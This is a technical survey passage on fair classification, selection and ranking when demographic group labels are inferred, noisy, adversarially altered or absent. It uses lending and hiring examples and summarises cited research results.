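Another method, FairDSR, applies the fairness constraint only to people whose group the lender can infer with confidence. The model still learns to predict repayment from everyone's data. Excluding the doubtful cases removes some wrong group labels from the constraint, so the recorded gap is closer to the true gap among the people who remain.

People whose group the lender can infer with confidence may be unlike the rest of their group. Suppose 60 of the 100 members of B live in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone belongs to B, and the lender is confident about only these 60. It approves half of them, to match an approval rate of 50% in group A. If the other 40 members of B have higher incomes and the lender approves 30 of them, the true approval rate for B is 60%, which is 10 points above A's even though the lender has met its constraint.

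This selection problem also affects thresholded estimates. Requiring more confidence in the group labels reduces mislabelling but may increase selection bias. A lender can find out which matters more only from a sample with known group membership that includes people whose inferred labels are doubtful.

### Proxies that are right about sets of people

A lender can train a fair model without knowing who belongs to group B, as long as it knows how many members of B each possible model would approve. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes proxies designed for this purpose. An organisation that has true group labels builds the proxy, which gives each person a number based on their other features. A lender without group labels then uses these numbers as weights in its fairness constraint.

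For approval rates, the proxy is good if the following two fractions are nearly equal for each group and for every model the lender might choose:

approved members of the group / all members of the group

sum of proxy values for approved applicants / sum of proxy values for all applicants

If the fractions never differ by more than α, a model that meets a tolerance when measured with the proxy can exceed that tolerance by at most 2α for the true groups. The proxy is multiaccurate if its total is right, on average, for every set of people that one of these models could approve.

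A proxy can meet this standard and still be useless for identifying individuals. Suppose the lender's model can use only income.

| Applicants | Members of A | Members of B | Proxy value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Low income | 55 | 45 | 0.45 |

If the lender approves everyone with a high income, the proxy values of the approved applicants add up to 30, the true number of approved members of B, and the lender gets the correct approval rates of 56% for A and 40% for B. Assigning everyone to their most probable group would instead label all 200 people as A.

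Diana and colleagues prove that a perfect proxy always exists for demographic parity. They group people who are identical on every feature the model can use, and set each person's proxy value to the fraction of their set that belongs to B. The model either approves or declines everyone in a set, so the proxy values of the approved people add up to exactly the number of approved members of B, and everyone's values add up to the size of B. The proof needs no assumption about how group membership relates to income, repayment or anything else.

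A weighted estimate is exact for the same reason when the proxies include all of a model's inputs. With many features, however, most sets of identical people are too small to give reliable shares. Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve because the proxy has to be right only for the larger sets that the lender's models can create. To build a multiaccurate proxy, Diana and colleagues repeatedly search for the model on which the current proxy is most wrong and adjust the proxy.

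The proxy can fail if the lender uses a model outside the planned class. Suppose 50 of the high-income applicants in the table own homes, and only 5 of them belong to B. If the lender adds home ownership to its model and approves only these 50, the true approval rates are 36% for A and 7% for B. The proxy still counts each of them as 0.3 of a member of B, which gives rates of 28% and 20%, so a gap of 29 points appears to be 8. BISG can fail in the same way for any model that uses income.

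Fairness in error rates is harder to guarantee than fairness in approval rates, because the proxy must be right about the people for whom a model makes wrong predictions, and nobody can identify them until their outcomes are known. A perfect proxy exists if group membership is unrelated to the outcome among people with identical features, but may not exist otherwise. The organisation building the proxy also needs outcome data for the lender's task or similar tasks.

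Diana and colleagues tested the harder case on census data from New York state, requiring models to be wrong equally often for each group. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance, and the groups were men and women, people above and below 40, and white and non-white people. When models predicted income and the groups were defined by race, those trained with the multiaccurate proxy had an error rate about 1 percentage point higher than those trained with the true groups, and the gap in error rates between groups was about 0.3 points larger.

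With age as the group, using the multiaccurate proxy gave nearly the same results as using the true groups. In both cases, reducing the gap from about 5 points to almost zero raised the error rate from about 25% to almost 29%. So nearly all of the lost accuracy came from requiring equal error rates rather than from having to infer people's ages. With two simpler proxies, the gap never fell below about 1 point.

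The clearest failure was on employment, with sex as the group. Models trained on true labels could trade accuracy for fairness sensibly, but models trained with any of the three proxies couldn't. Diana and colleagues suggest that training may not have finished, the approximations may have been too rough, or no simple linear proxy like theirs was good enough.

In another task, predicting whether someone had lived at the same address a year earlier, no proxy reduced the gap between white and non-white people below 0.8 points, while training with the true labels could bring it close to zero. The proxies may not be the cause, since the fair-training algorithm sometimes missed its target by a similar amount even with true labels. All the failures were visible during training, so an organisation with true labels can check a proxy before sharing it.

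A simpler proxy, an ordinary linear regression of group membership on the other features, often performed close to the multiaccurate proxy and often beat a classifier that gave each person a single label. A lender choosing what to try first would probably gain more, and more easily, from keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them than from the full multiaccurate procedure.

### What happened when researchers compared methods

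Celis and colleagues compared several methods on the US income data and COMPAS. For the income data, they changed the recorded sex of 30% of women and 10% of men, and gave the correct error rates to every method that could use them. The table shows averages over 50 repetitions. The ratio is the lowest group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the highest group's.

| Method | Income data, by sex: accuracy | Ratio | COMPAS, by race: accuracy | Ratio |
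|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80% | 0.31 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Recorded groups, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.86 |
| Stricter tolerance, true gap up to 10 points | 78% | 0.69 | – | – |
| Stricter tolerance, true gap up to 4 points | 67% | 0.85 | – | – |
| Corrected constraints, target 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 | 66% | 0.73 |
| Corrected constraints, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 | 55% | 0.91 |

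There are no COMPAS results for the stricter tolerance because that test used three racial groups. On the income data, correcting the constraints instead of using the recorded groups raised the ratio from 0.68 to 0.85 with no loss of accuracy. But the standard errors for those two ratios are 0.24 and 0.15, so the improvement could be due to chance. The ratios also may not refer to the true groups, because the paper describes measuring fairness on a noisy version of the test data.

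Making the models fair harms their predictions more than the accuracy figures show. About 24% of people in the income data earn more than $50,000, so predicting that nobody does would be about 76% accurate. The models with a target of 0.9 were no more accurate than that. On COMPAS, the corrected constraints were 55% accurate at the same target, while giving everyone the same prediction would be about 53% accurate.

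Celis and colleagues score each method by adding its accuracy to its ratio. A lottery that gave a random 1% of people a favourable prediction would score higher than every method in the table, because it would be about as accurate as giving everyone an unfavourable prediction and its ratio would be close to 1. A lender should instead compare methods at the same level of fairness, by how many good borrowers they turn down and how many bad loans they make.

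Post-processing, which adjusts a finished model, also did well in these tests. On the income data, with white and non-white people as the groups and the false positive rate as the measure, it gave 80% accuracy and a ratio of 0.90. The corrected constraints with a target of 0.9 gave 77% and 0.88, and soft group assignments gave 76% and 0.92.

A broader comparison found little advantage in methods designed to handle wrong group labels. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested 14 ways of training a classifier on four tasks: predicting public health insurance, employment, law school admission and whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. They randomly flipped between 10% and 90% of the group labels (male or female), ran each test ten times, and measured fairness with the true labels.

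Four methods performed consistently well. Two were ordinary fair-training methods that assume the group labels are correct. One of these weights people by their group and outcome, and the other is the reductions approach from the first section. The third was built for labels randomized for privacy, and the fourth uses no group labels. Soft group assignments had poor accuracy on all four tasks and gave unstable results. The other method from Wang and colleagues was also inaccurate on at least some tasks. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that lenders and others may not always need the more complex methods.

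Their results are less surprising given that they flipped the labels at random. Such errors are independent, so an ordinary method that aims for full equality needs no correction unless the labels are close to useless. With two groups, flipping 90% of the labels mostly swaps the groups' names, so it is no harder a test than flipping 10%.

The tests were also easy in other ways. On law school admission and diabetes, models with no fairness constraint already treated men and women about equally, so the methods had little to correct. The fairness measure averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If women had a true positive rate 10 points below men's and a false positive rate 10 points above, the measure would be zero.

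Ghosh and colleagues found that four of the methods that performed poorly, including both from Wang and colleagues, gave a person's recorded sex more weight than any other feature. This is a useful warning sign, because relying heavily on a label that may be wrong is risky even if the training method allows for errors.

None of these comparisons matches the car lender's situation, because the lender's labelling errors are related to income. A good benchmark would use race inferred from real names and addresses for training, and self-reported race for measuring fairness.

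### Labelled data, and what changes later

Every method here needs some knowledge of the true groups. If group B is a tenth of applicants, a lender that wants to measure B's mislabelling rate on 500 of its members has to ask roughly 5,000 applicants which group they belong to, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. A multiaccurate proxy needs larger samples that also include the model's inputs. Diana and colleagues used data on about 40,000 to 196,000 people for each task.

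For the car lender, such a proxy is the most promising choice because it doesn't require independent errors and can take income into account. However, the data needed to build it is hard to find. Mortgage records include race and income, but mortgage applicants differ from car loan applicants. Diana and colleagues warn that their results depend on the proxy's builder and user having data from the same population. If the populations differ at the start or diverge later, a lender without true labels may not notice. Diana and colleagues therefore consider proxies second-best, for use only when nobody can collect the real group data.

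The error matrix can also change after the lender starts using its model. If the model doesn't use the recorded group, new labelling errors don't affect its decisions, but they do affect the lender's monitoring and any later retraining. If the model sets different cut-offs for each recorded group, new errors immediately change who gets a loan.

A change in group sizes can make a tolerance out of date even if the error matrix stays the same. In the example with a 2.4-point limit, suppose group B falls from 10% of applicants to 5%, while a tenth of each group's labels are still wrong. Only a third of the people recorded as B now belong to it, and the shrinkage factor drops from 0.49 to 0.32. A lender that retrained its model with the old limit could have a true gap of almost 8 points instead of 5. Corrected constraints would avoid this problem because they use each true group's label error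 rates, which haven't changed. They would need a new matrix if those rates changed, for example if more members of B moved to neighbourhoods where most people belong to A.

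## What happens to quotas, shortlists and rankings?

The car lender can approve everyone it expects to repay, so a wrong group label for one applicant need not affect anyone else. But if an employer with 20 interview places gives one reserved for group B to a mislabelled member of group A, a member of B loses that place. The employer also can't count on errors averaging out over thousands of decisions, because people will judge the one list it produces.

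### Ten reserved places

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and a random tenth of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 180 people are recorded as B, but only half of them belong to B. The employer reserves 10 of its 20 places for people recorded as B, gives the other 10 to people recorded as A, and chooses at random within each recorded group. On average, about 5 of the 20 people chosen belong to B, although the employer's records always show ten. About 15% of selections made this way would include three or fewer members of B, and only about 1 in 500 would include the intended ten.

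Employers don't choose at random, though. Suppose this employer rates every candidate and fills its list only from the top-rated ones. The table shows how many members of B to expect among the 20. In every row, the 10 members of B recorded as A are typical of their group.

| Who is top-rated, and whom the employer mislabels | Top-rated people recorded as B (from A, from B) | Members of B, 10 places reserved | Members of B, no places reserved |
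|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of each group, random errors | 36, 36 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 40% of A and 10% of B, random errors | 36, 9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% of A and 40% of B, random errors | 9, 36 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 40% of each group, errors in A only among the top-rated | 90, 36 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% of each group, errors in A only among the rest | 0, 36 | 10.1 | 2.0 |

The second row is the most worrying, because employers tend to reserve places for groups that score badly, and mislabelled members of A then win most of those places.

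BISG's errors, which are related to income, might produce something closer to the last row. If ratings rise with income, few of the white people it labels as Black will compete for reserved places. But it could also label the best-rated Black candidates as white and so shut them out of places meant for them. (Candidates may also misreport their group to gain a place, a problem that *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) studies for randomly selected citizens' panels.)

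### Selecting by probability

Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, avoid giving each candidate a single label. Their method uses each candidate's probability of belonging to each group, and looks for the list with the highest total score whose expected group counts meet the quota:

fewest allowed − δn ≤ sum of chosen candidates' probabilities of belonging to the group ≤ most allowed + δn

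Here n is the number of places and δ is a small margin. In the shortlist example with random errors, people recorded as B have a 50% chance of belonging to B, and those recorded as A have about a 1% chance. For the shortlist to include ten members of B on average, the employer would have to fill all 20 places with people recorded as B. That shuts out everyone recorded as A, including 810 members of A and 10 members of B, however good they are. The number of members of B would still vary from list to list, and would be between 6 and 14 about 97% of the time.

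The probabilities must depend on scores. In the table's second row, half of the people recorded as B belong to B, but only a fifth of the top-rated ones do. An employer that used 50% for all of them would fill its list with the top-rated people recorded as B, expect ten members of B and get four. Mehrotra and Celis object to borrowing error rates from methods for training classifiers for the same reason, since many of those methods assume one set of rates per group.

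Finding the best list is hard. Even with only two groups, deciding whether any list meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Mehrotra and Celis therefore let the computer choose fractions of people, which relaxes the problem into a linear program. With two groups, this program has a best solution with at most two people partly chosen. The method includes them in full, so the list may be two places too long.

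They prove that with p groups, the following all hold with probability at least 1 − 4p × e^(−δ²n/3):

- The list's total score is at least as high as that of the best list that truly meets the quota.
- The list has at most p people too many.
- Each group's true count breaks the quota by at most p + 2δn people.

The last limit is far too loose for a shortlist. With two groups and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 37 people on a list of 20. The allowed error is 249 people for 1,000 places and 782 for 10,000. The proof also assumes that the probabilities are right and that one candidate's membership is independent of another's.

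The method did much better in tests than this guarantee requires. Each test in the table involved selecting 100 candidates or images, with the goal of equal representation. The figures show the average difference between the number of places that went to the most and least represented groups, converted from the paper's fairness scores.

| Test | No quota | Quota on most probable group | One error rate per recorded group | Individual probabilities |
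|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated candidates, two groups | 19 | over 30 | under 8 | under 8 |
| Surnames and incomes, four races | 72 | 21 | 16 | 11 |
| Image search results, two groups | 52 | 21 or more | 21 | 14 |

In the first test, labelling candidates with their most probable group and applying a quota to those labels made the list less equal than using no quota. The minority was 40% of the 500 candidates, and both groups had similar scores, so choosing the best 100 gave the minority about 40 places. About 40% of the people labelled as the minority belonged to the majority, while only 10% of those labelled as the majority belonged to the minority. A list with 50 people from each labelled group therefore had about 30 + 5 = 35 members of the minority. Equal representation needed roughly 80 people labelled as the minority. Even then, chance would leave an average gap of about 7 places between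 the groups, so the methods that used probabilities did about as well as any method could.

The second test drew 1,000 surnames from the US census, assigned each person a race based on the surname's racial make-up, and used an income typical of that race as the score. The probabilities were based on the surname alone and ignored the link between income and race, which may be why a gap of 11 places remained. Equal representation lowered the total score by up to a third, because without a quota some races had only about 7 of the 100 places. The third test chose from pictures for 41 occupations in which one gender dominated the results, and tried to balance pictures of that gender with the rest.

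Another simulation flipped up to half of the race labels among 2,000 candidates, with Black candidates scoring lower on average. Fairness stayed above 0.94 with the score-based probabilities, on a scale where 1 means exact proportional representation. With one error rate per recorded group, fairness fell to 0.74, the same as with no quota. At a 50% error rate the labels are useless, so the score-based method must have inferred race from scores, experience and qualifications. An employer might find that harder to defend than inferring race from surnames.

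### Rankings built on inferred groups

People near the top of a ranking get most of the attention. LinkedIn developed a re-ranking algorithm, DetConstSort, that aims to give each group at least its share (rounded down) of the first k positions, for every k. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tests what happens when the algorithm's group labels come from software that guesses race and gender.

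One study used real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 US startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. Gender labels were self-identified, while race labels were the majority view of three crowd workers who looked at each person's photo. The study then re-ranked each list using either these labels or guesses from names or faces.

For the chess players, every re-ranking based on guesses was much less fair than the one based on the better labels, and one was less fair than the original ranking. In that one, the software had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men. These men took positions meant for Hispanic men, who ended up with less representation than before the re-ranking. The name-based tools also labelled some high-scoring Asian men as women, so the algorithm did less to move women up the list, and women received less attention than in the original ranking.

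The original ranking of founders was already fairly balanced. All five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were really white or Asian, so Hispanic men remained under-represented. One tool also mislabelled three high-scoring Black men as white or Asian. To make up for their apparent absence, the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions, which left Black men over-represented.

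The equestrian re-rankings were closer to fair on average, but most of the tools confused Asian men with white men, so Asian men stayed under-represented. The exception correctly identified six of the seven Asian men. With groups this small, one or two labels can decide the result, so it is hard to say which tool is best. The problem is still real for an employer with a short list.

A standard measure of ranking quality barely changed in any of these cases, so a company that monitored only quality wouldn't notice the failures. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred groups in fair rankings unless the inferences are extremely accurate. They also doubt that using probabilities would solve the problem, since it makes rankings fair only on average. They consider fairness on average acceptable for online dating but not for hiring.

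### What no ranking can promise

Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, show that uncertain group membership limits how reliably any method can balance the top of a ranking. Suppose each candidate independently has a 50% chance of belonging to either of two groups. Whichever candidates the employer puts in the top two positions, there is a 50% chance that both belong to the same group. No method can avoid this without more information about the candidates.

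The allowance for error therefore has to depend on the position. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that there are sets of candidates for whom no ranking can keep a group's excess over its limit, as a fraction of that limit, below:

√(ln(1 / 4δ) / 2U)

Here U is the most members of the group that the rule allows in the first k positions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Suppose each of four groups may fill at most a quarter of the positions and the employer wants 95% confidence. The tightest limit the employer can promise is then about 7 people from a group in the first 20 positions, instead of 5. The limit is about 29 instead of 25 in the first 100, and about 264 instead of 250 in the first 1,000.

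Their method comes close to this limit in theory. It finds the ranking with the highest total score whose expected group counts stay within a relaxed limit at every position, and the relaxation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. But the constants are so large that, with two groups and 95% confidence, the main formula restricts nothing on lists shorter than about 70,000 people. They also describe a tighter version for quotas of this kind. In their experiments, they replaced the formula with a much smaller allowance chosen by trial, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results.

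This method also solves a linear program that can assign fractions of people to positions, but rounding is harder when order matters. Suppose the solution assigns half of each position k to the k-th best woman and half to the k-th best man. Tossing a coin to choose between a list of only women and a list of only men would match those probabilities, but neither list would be balanced. Mehrotra and Vishnoi instead use a rounding technique that merges the possible rankings step by step, which keeps each published list close to the expected counts.

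They tested the method by repeatedly ranking 25 out of 500 candidates or images. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal representation, and gave more weight to the top positions. On simulated data like that of the first subset test, the method scored about 0.81. Rankings with no fairness rule scored 0.75, and existing fair-ranking methods that used the most probable group scored 0.68 or less when their constraints were strict. On image search results, the new method scored 0.81 and the existing ones at most 0.77.

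The third test used the same chess players as the study by Ghosh and colleagues, divided into four groups by race and gender. The new method scored 0.67 and the existing ones about 0.61, even though the probabilities of group membership were inaccurate. Only 31% of the players given more than a 75% probability of being non-white men were in fact non-white men.

Here every method improved on the unadjusted ranking, whereas one of the re-rankings by Ghosh and colleagues made it worse. The different targets probably explain part of the difference. A list of mostly white men is very far from equal representation of four groups, so even poor labels can bring it closer. DetConstSort aimed for each group's share of the players, so re-ranking could improve the list less and was more likely to harm it.

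Another approach shuffles the ranking without using group membership. Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking*, draw random rankings, with those closer to the original order being more likely. In a test with ten people in two equal groups, this made very unfair rankings considerably fairer and fair ones slightly less fair. In a second simulation, more shuffling reduced the rankings' quality.

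### Auditing a finished list

Even with perfect labels, one short list is weak evidence about how it was chosen. If the employer chose 20 of the 1,000 applicants at random, 12% of its lists would have nobody from B. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) therefore tests whether a fair random draw from the available pool could plausibly have produced a given ranking. Wrong labels would distort this test. The employer's file shows 180 members of B instead of 100, and a random draw would miss all 180 only about 2% of the time.

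With inferred labels, a ranking can look balanced when it isn't. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two men ranked above two women. If the software mislabels the second man and the last woman, the recorded order is man, woman, woman, man, which looks fair.

Without further assumptions, inferred labels provably can't distinguish a perfectly fair ranking process from a maximally unfair one. Suppose an auditor sees that everyone recorded as A scores above everyone recorded as B. If the labels are correct, the process is about as unfair as it could be. But the auditor would see the same data if the software had guessed people's groups from their scores and true group were unrelated to score, in which case the process would be fair.

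Fabris and colleagues' approach of counting groups without labelling individuals can help if the auditor has some true labels. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to search results. The people or pages that match a search differ from the rest of the database, so the software's usual error rates may not apply to them. The method therefore runs the same search on a separate labelled collection and measures the errors among its top results.

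A test on 97 Wikipedia searches used 10,000 labelled articles for the correction. Simply counting the software's labels gave an average error in a fairness score of 0.068 for gender and 0.212 for geographic location. The best method cut these errors to 0.037 and 0.132. Nearly all the methods estimated group shares less accurately for the top 50 results than for the top 1,000. The method gives no confidence intervals. A hiring platform's labelled collection might also contain only people who chose to disclose their group.

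Newer selection methods don't necessarily account for uncertain group labels. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) speeds up the search for fair shortlists by treating candidates with the same group labels as interchangeable. If the labels are wrong, swapping two such candidates can change how many members of a group are actually on the list without changing the recorded count.

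## What survives deliberate misreporting, or having no group data?

Most of the labelling errors discussed so far came from proxies, missing answers or privacy noise. People can also misstate their group on purpose, and they have most reason to do so when a benefit depends on it. Brazil's federal universities reserve places for Black, brown and Indigenous students, and at first many accepted each applicant's own declaration. Some white applicants claimed reserved places, and in 2016 the Federal University of Pelotas expelled a group of medical students over such claims. Many universities now use panels that judge applicants' race by their appearance, not their ancestry. This replaces self-identification with perceived race, so a panel can reject someone who sincerely identifies as brown but looks white to its members.

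### How few false labels it takes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The lender approves 540 members of A (60%) and 40 members of B (40%). If someone relabels 31 of B's declined applicants as members of A, the recorded approval rates become 540 of 931 for A and 40 of 69 for B, which both round to 58%. Mislabeling 3.1% of applicants therefore hides a 20-point gap. With two groups of 500 and the same original approval rates, hiding the gap this way would take 100 false labels.

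The earlier methods for known error rates don't help, because the adversary can choose whom to relabel after seeing everyone's features and outcomes. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) proposes a training method for this case. The adversary may change the recorded group of any fraction η of the people in the training data. The lender knows η, or an upper limit on it, but not who has a false label. It wants the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's to be at least τ. The method picks the most accurate model that passes two tests on the altered file, apart from a small margin for sampling error:

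ratio for the recorded groups ≥ τ × [(1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ)]²

approved members of each recorded group, as a share of all applicants ≥ λ − η

The lender has to supply a number λ such that, under the best fair model, the approved members of each true group make up at least a share λ of all applicants. The first test is looser than the real target because the adversary may have made the best fair model look unfair. The second test rules out models that approve so few members of a group that a small number of false labels could greatly change the ratio.

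With enough data, and if η is less than half of λ, the model's error rate is at most about 2η above that of the most accurate fair model. Its ratio for the true groups falls short of the target by at most about:

8ητ / (λ − 2η)

Suppose the best fair model would approve half of each group in the example. The 50 approved members of B are 5% of all applicants, so λ is 5%. If the target is 0.8 and one label in 1,000 is false, the shortfall is at most 0.13. If five labels in 1,000 are false, the formula allows a shortfall of 0.8, which is the whole target, so there is no guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover the case with 31 false labels.

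Celis and colleagues prove that, for reasonably flexible types of model, no method can reduce the worst-case shortfall by more than a constant factor without a large loss of accuracy. They also prove that the limit λ is necessary. If the lender has no such limit and the target is 0.8, no method can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 and useful accuracy, however few labels are false.

They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, with men and women as the groups. Their simulated adversaries relabelled 3.5% of people, choosing those whom the best fair model most confidently predicted would reoffend. When the adversary chose people who did reoffend, the new method reached a ratio of 0.92 with 60% accuracy, compared with 0.87 and 65% for post-processing and 0.80 and 67% for a model with no fairness constraint. When the adversary chose people who didn't reoffend, the new method reached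 0.91 with 61% accuracy and clearly beat post-processing, but the stricter tolerance of Lamy and colleagues reached 0.97 with 57%. The new method withstood both attacks but lost substantial accuracy.

Assuming that errors are random can reduce accuracy when they are not. In a test on artificial data where an adversary relabelled 5% of people, the corrected constraints from the earlier section on training lost 20 points of accuracy. The new method lost almost none, but neither did a model with no fairness constraint, which already met the target. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the wrong correction is harmful than that the new method helps.

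### Why some unfairness is unavoidable

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study an adversary who can replace a randomly selected fraction α of the records, including their features and outcomes. Their proof constructs two situations that call for different models but produce the same corrupted data.

To adapt it to lending, suppose a lender has 10,000 training records, 1,000 of them from group B, and must choose between two models that differ only on two rare occupations. One model approves florists and declines beekeepers, and the other does the reverse. In the first situation, the florists are members of B who would repay and the beekeepers are members of A who would default. In the second, the florists are members of A who would default and the beekeepers are members of B who would repay.

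The adversary controls 100 records and turns them into 50 florists and 50 beekeepers of the kind found in the other situation. The file now contains 50 florists and 50 beekeepers of each kind, whichever situation is real. The lender can't tell the two situations apart, so in at least one of them it has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong model. The wrong model declines 50 members of B whom the right one would approve (5% of the group) and approves 50 more members of A (0.6% of the group), which makes the disparity 5.6 points larger. A larger file doesn't help, since the number of fake records grows with it.

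In general, the adversary can force an extra disparity, up to a maximum of 100 points, of at least:

α / [2 × A's share × B's share × (1 − α)]

With 1% of records corrupted, this is 2 points if the groups are equal, 5.6 points if B is a tenth of the population, and 51 points if B is a hundredth. The same 50 people make up a larger share of a smaller group, so fewer fake records can hide how a model treats it. Celis and colleagues' limit grows in the same way when the adversary can change only group labels, because λ can't exceed the smallest group's share.

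Konstantinov and Lampert prove a similar result in which the wrong model is exactly as accurate as the right one. The extra disparity is then at least α / (2 × B's share), or 5 points in the example.

These bounds describe the hardest problems rather than typical ones. In the example, even the better model has a disparity of 94 points, and a lender that could also approve everybody would avoid disparity whatever the file contained. But the bounds aren't much too pessimistic about the worst case, because Konstantinov and Lampert also describe methods that match them, up to a constant factor, when data are plentiful.

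*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) reaches more optimistic results by letting the model ignore some applicants' features at random and decide those cases by a weighted coin toss. Requiring demographic parity then reduces accuracy by an amount at most proportional to α. For equal opportunity, the loss is proportional to the square root of α, which is much larger when α is small. For equalized odds, the adversary can still cause a large loss.

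However, their definition requires parity only in the corrupted data. By their formula, corrupting 1% of records can change a group's approval rate by up to 9 percentage points if the group makes up a tenth of the population. The coin tosses therefore protect the lender's accuracy but don't guarantee parity for the true groups.

### Why parity can't be certified without group data

Now suppose nobody has tampered with the file, but it contains no group labels and nothing with a known link to group membership. The lender has approved some applicants and declined others. A short argument proves that it can't certify parity:

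1. The people it approved might be exactly the members of A, and the people it declined exactly the members of B. The disparity would then be 100 points.
2. Group membership might instead be unrelated to the decision, so that both groups have the same approval rate.
3. The lender's file is the same in both cases, so any test based on it gives the same answer. A test that certifies parity in the second case also certifies it in the first, where it is false.

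The exceptions are rules that approve everyone, decline everyone or give everyone the same chance in a lottery. Knowing the groups' sizes doesn't help much, as the example of 200 applicants in the first section shows. Proxies can narrow the range of possible disparities, but only if somebody knows how they relate to group membership.

The same reasoning applies to errors. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They therefore require fairness only for groups that a reasonably simple rule can describe, such as Black women over 50. Their rules use recorded characteristics such as race and sex, so a lender without group data can't use the method.

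### A limit on any large group's loss

A lender without group data can still limit how badly its model performs for any group above a minimum size. Suppose the model makes 80 wrong decisions about 1,000 applicants. A group of at least 200 people can't contain more than 80 of those mistakes, so its error rate is at most 40%:

group's error rate ≤ overall error rate / smallest group's share

This limit doesn't restrict who benefits from the mistakes. All 80 could be refusals of members of B who would have repaid. It also requires no special training. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that if a model gives everyone a definite yes or no, minimising the error rate of the worst-off fifth is the same as minimising the overall error rate, provided the best overall rate is below 20%.

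We can gain more with a graded loss, which penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the least favourable mix of people instead of the average one. The lender only needs to know the size of the smallest group.

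To calculate the average loss of a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, give each member a weight of 5, give everyone else 0, and average over all applicants. The lender doesn't know who should get the 5s. But it knows that every weight is between 0 and 5, so none is more than 4 away from 1, and the average squared distance from 1 is at most 16. DRO considers every weighting that has an average of 1 and stays within this limit, and trains the model to reduce the highest loss that any of them produces. The true group's weighting is one of them, so its loss can't be higher. In general:

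limit on the average squared distance = (1 / smallest group's share − 1)²

The limit of 16 is larger than it needs to be, because the group's actual average squared distance is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. A limit of 16 also covers sets as small as 6% of applicants, so training protects many sets of people smaller than any real group.

Hashimoto and colleagues were mainly concerned with products that lose the users they serve badly. When those users leave, the next version has less data about their group and serves it even worse. In a simulation with ordinary training, two groups were served equally well at first, but one group's accuracy usually collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%.

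They also asked people to retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, and used the answers to simulate who would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would continue from 70% to 85%. The figures for Standard American English fell slightly. Participants' comments suggest they particularly valued help with slang, so some of the improvement may not come from a lower loss.

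Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. The car lender could use the method to limit its worst errors, but not to show that it treats Black and white borrowers alike.

### Outliers and wrong outcomes

DRO concentrates on people for whom the model appears to do badly, and for some of them this is only because of errors in the data. Suppose a lender's file wrongly records 60 of 1,000 borrowers as having defaulted. A good model will seem badly wrong about them, and in the example above there are enough of them for DRO to protect. In their survey of fairness with incomplete demographics, Wang and colleagues also object that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases.

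This puts the section's two problems in conflict, because the usual defence against an adversary gives less weight to records that don't fit, while DRO gives them more. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist corrupted data. Cao (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proves a worst-group guarantee that holds even when outcomes are arbitrarily wrong, but only for a single-neuron model and only when the groups are known.

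Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to ignore isolated outliers. They train a second model, the adversary, to find kinds of people for whom the first model does badly. The adversary sees features and outcomes but not groups, and gives each of the n people in the data a score. That score determines how much the person counts in the first model's training:

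weight = 1 + n × person's score / sum of all scores

The first model is then trained to do better on the people with high weights, and training alternates between the two. The adversary is deliberately simple, so it can raise the weight of "people with low incomes who repaid" but not of 60 unrelated borrowers scattered across the file.

The table shows AUC for the worst-off race or sex group. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The DRO figures are for a version tuned for overall AUC.

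| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting clearly beat DRO, but its gains over ordinary training were small, and it did slightly worse on COMPAS. The smallest group in the income data improved the most, with its AUC rising from 0.875 to 0.942.

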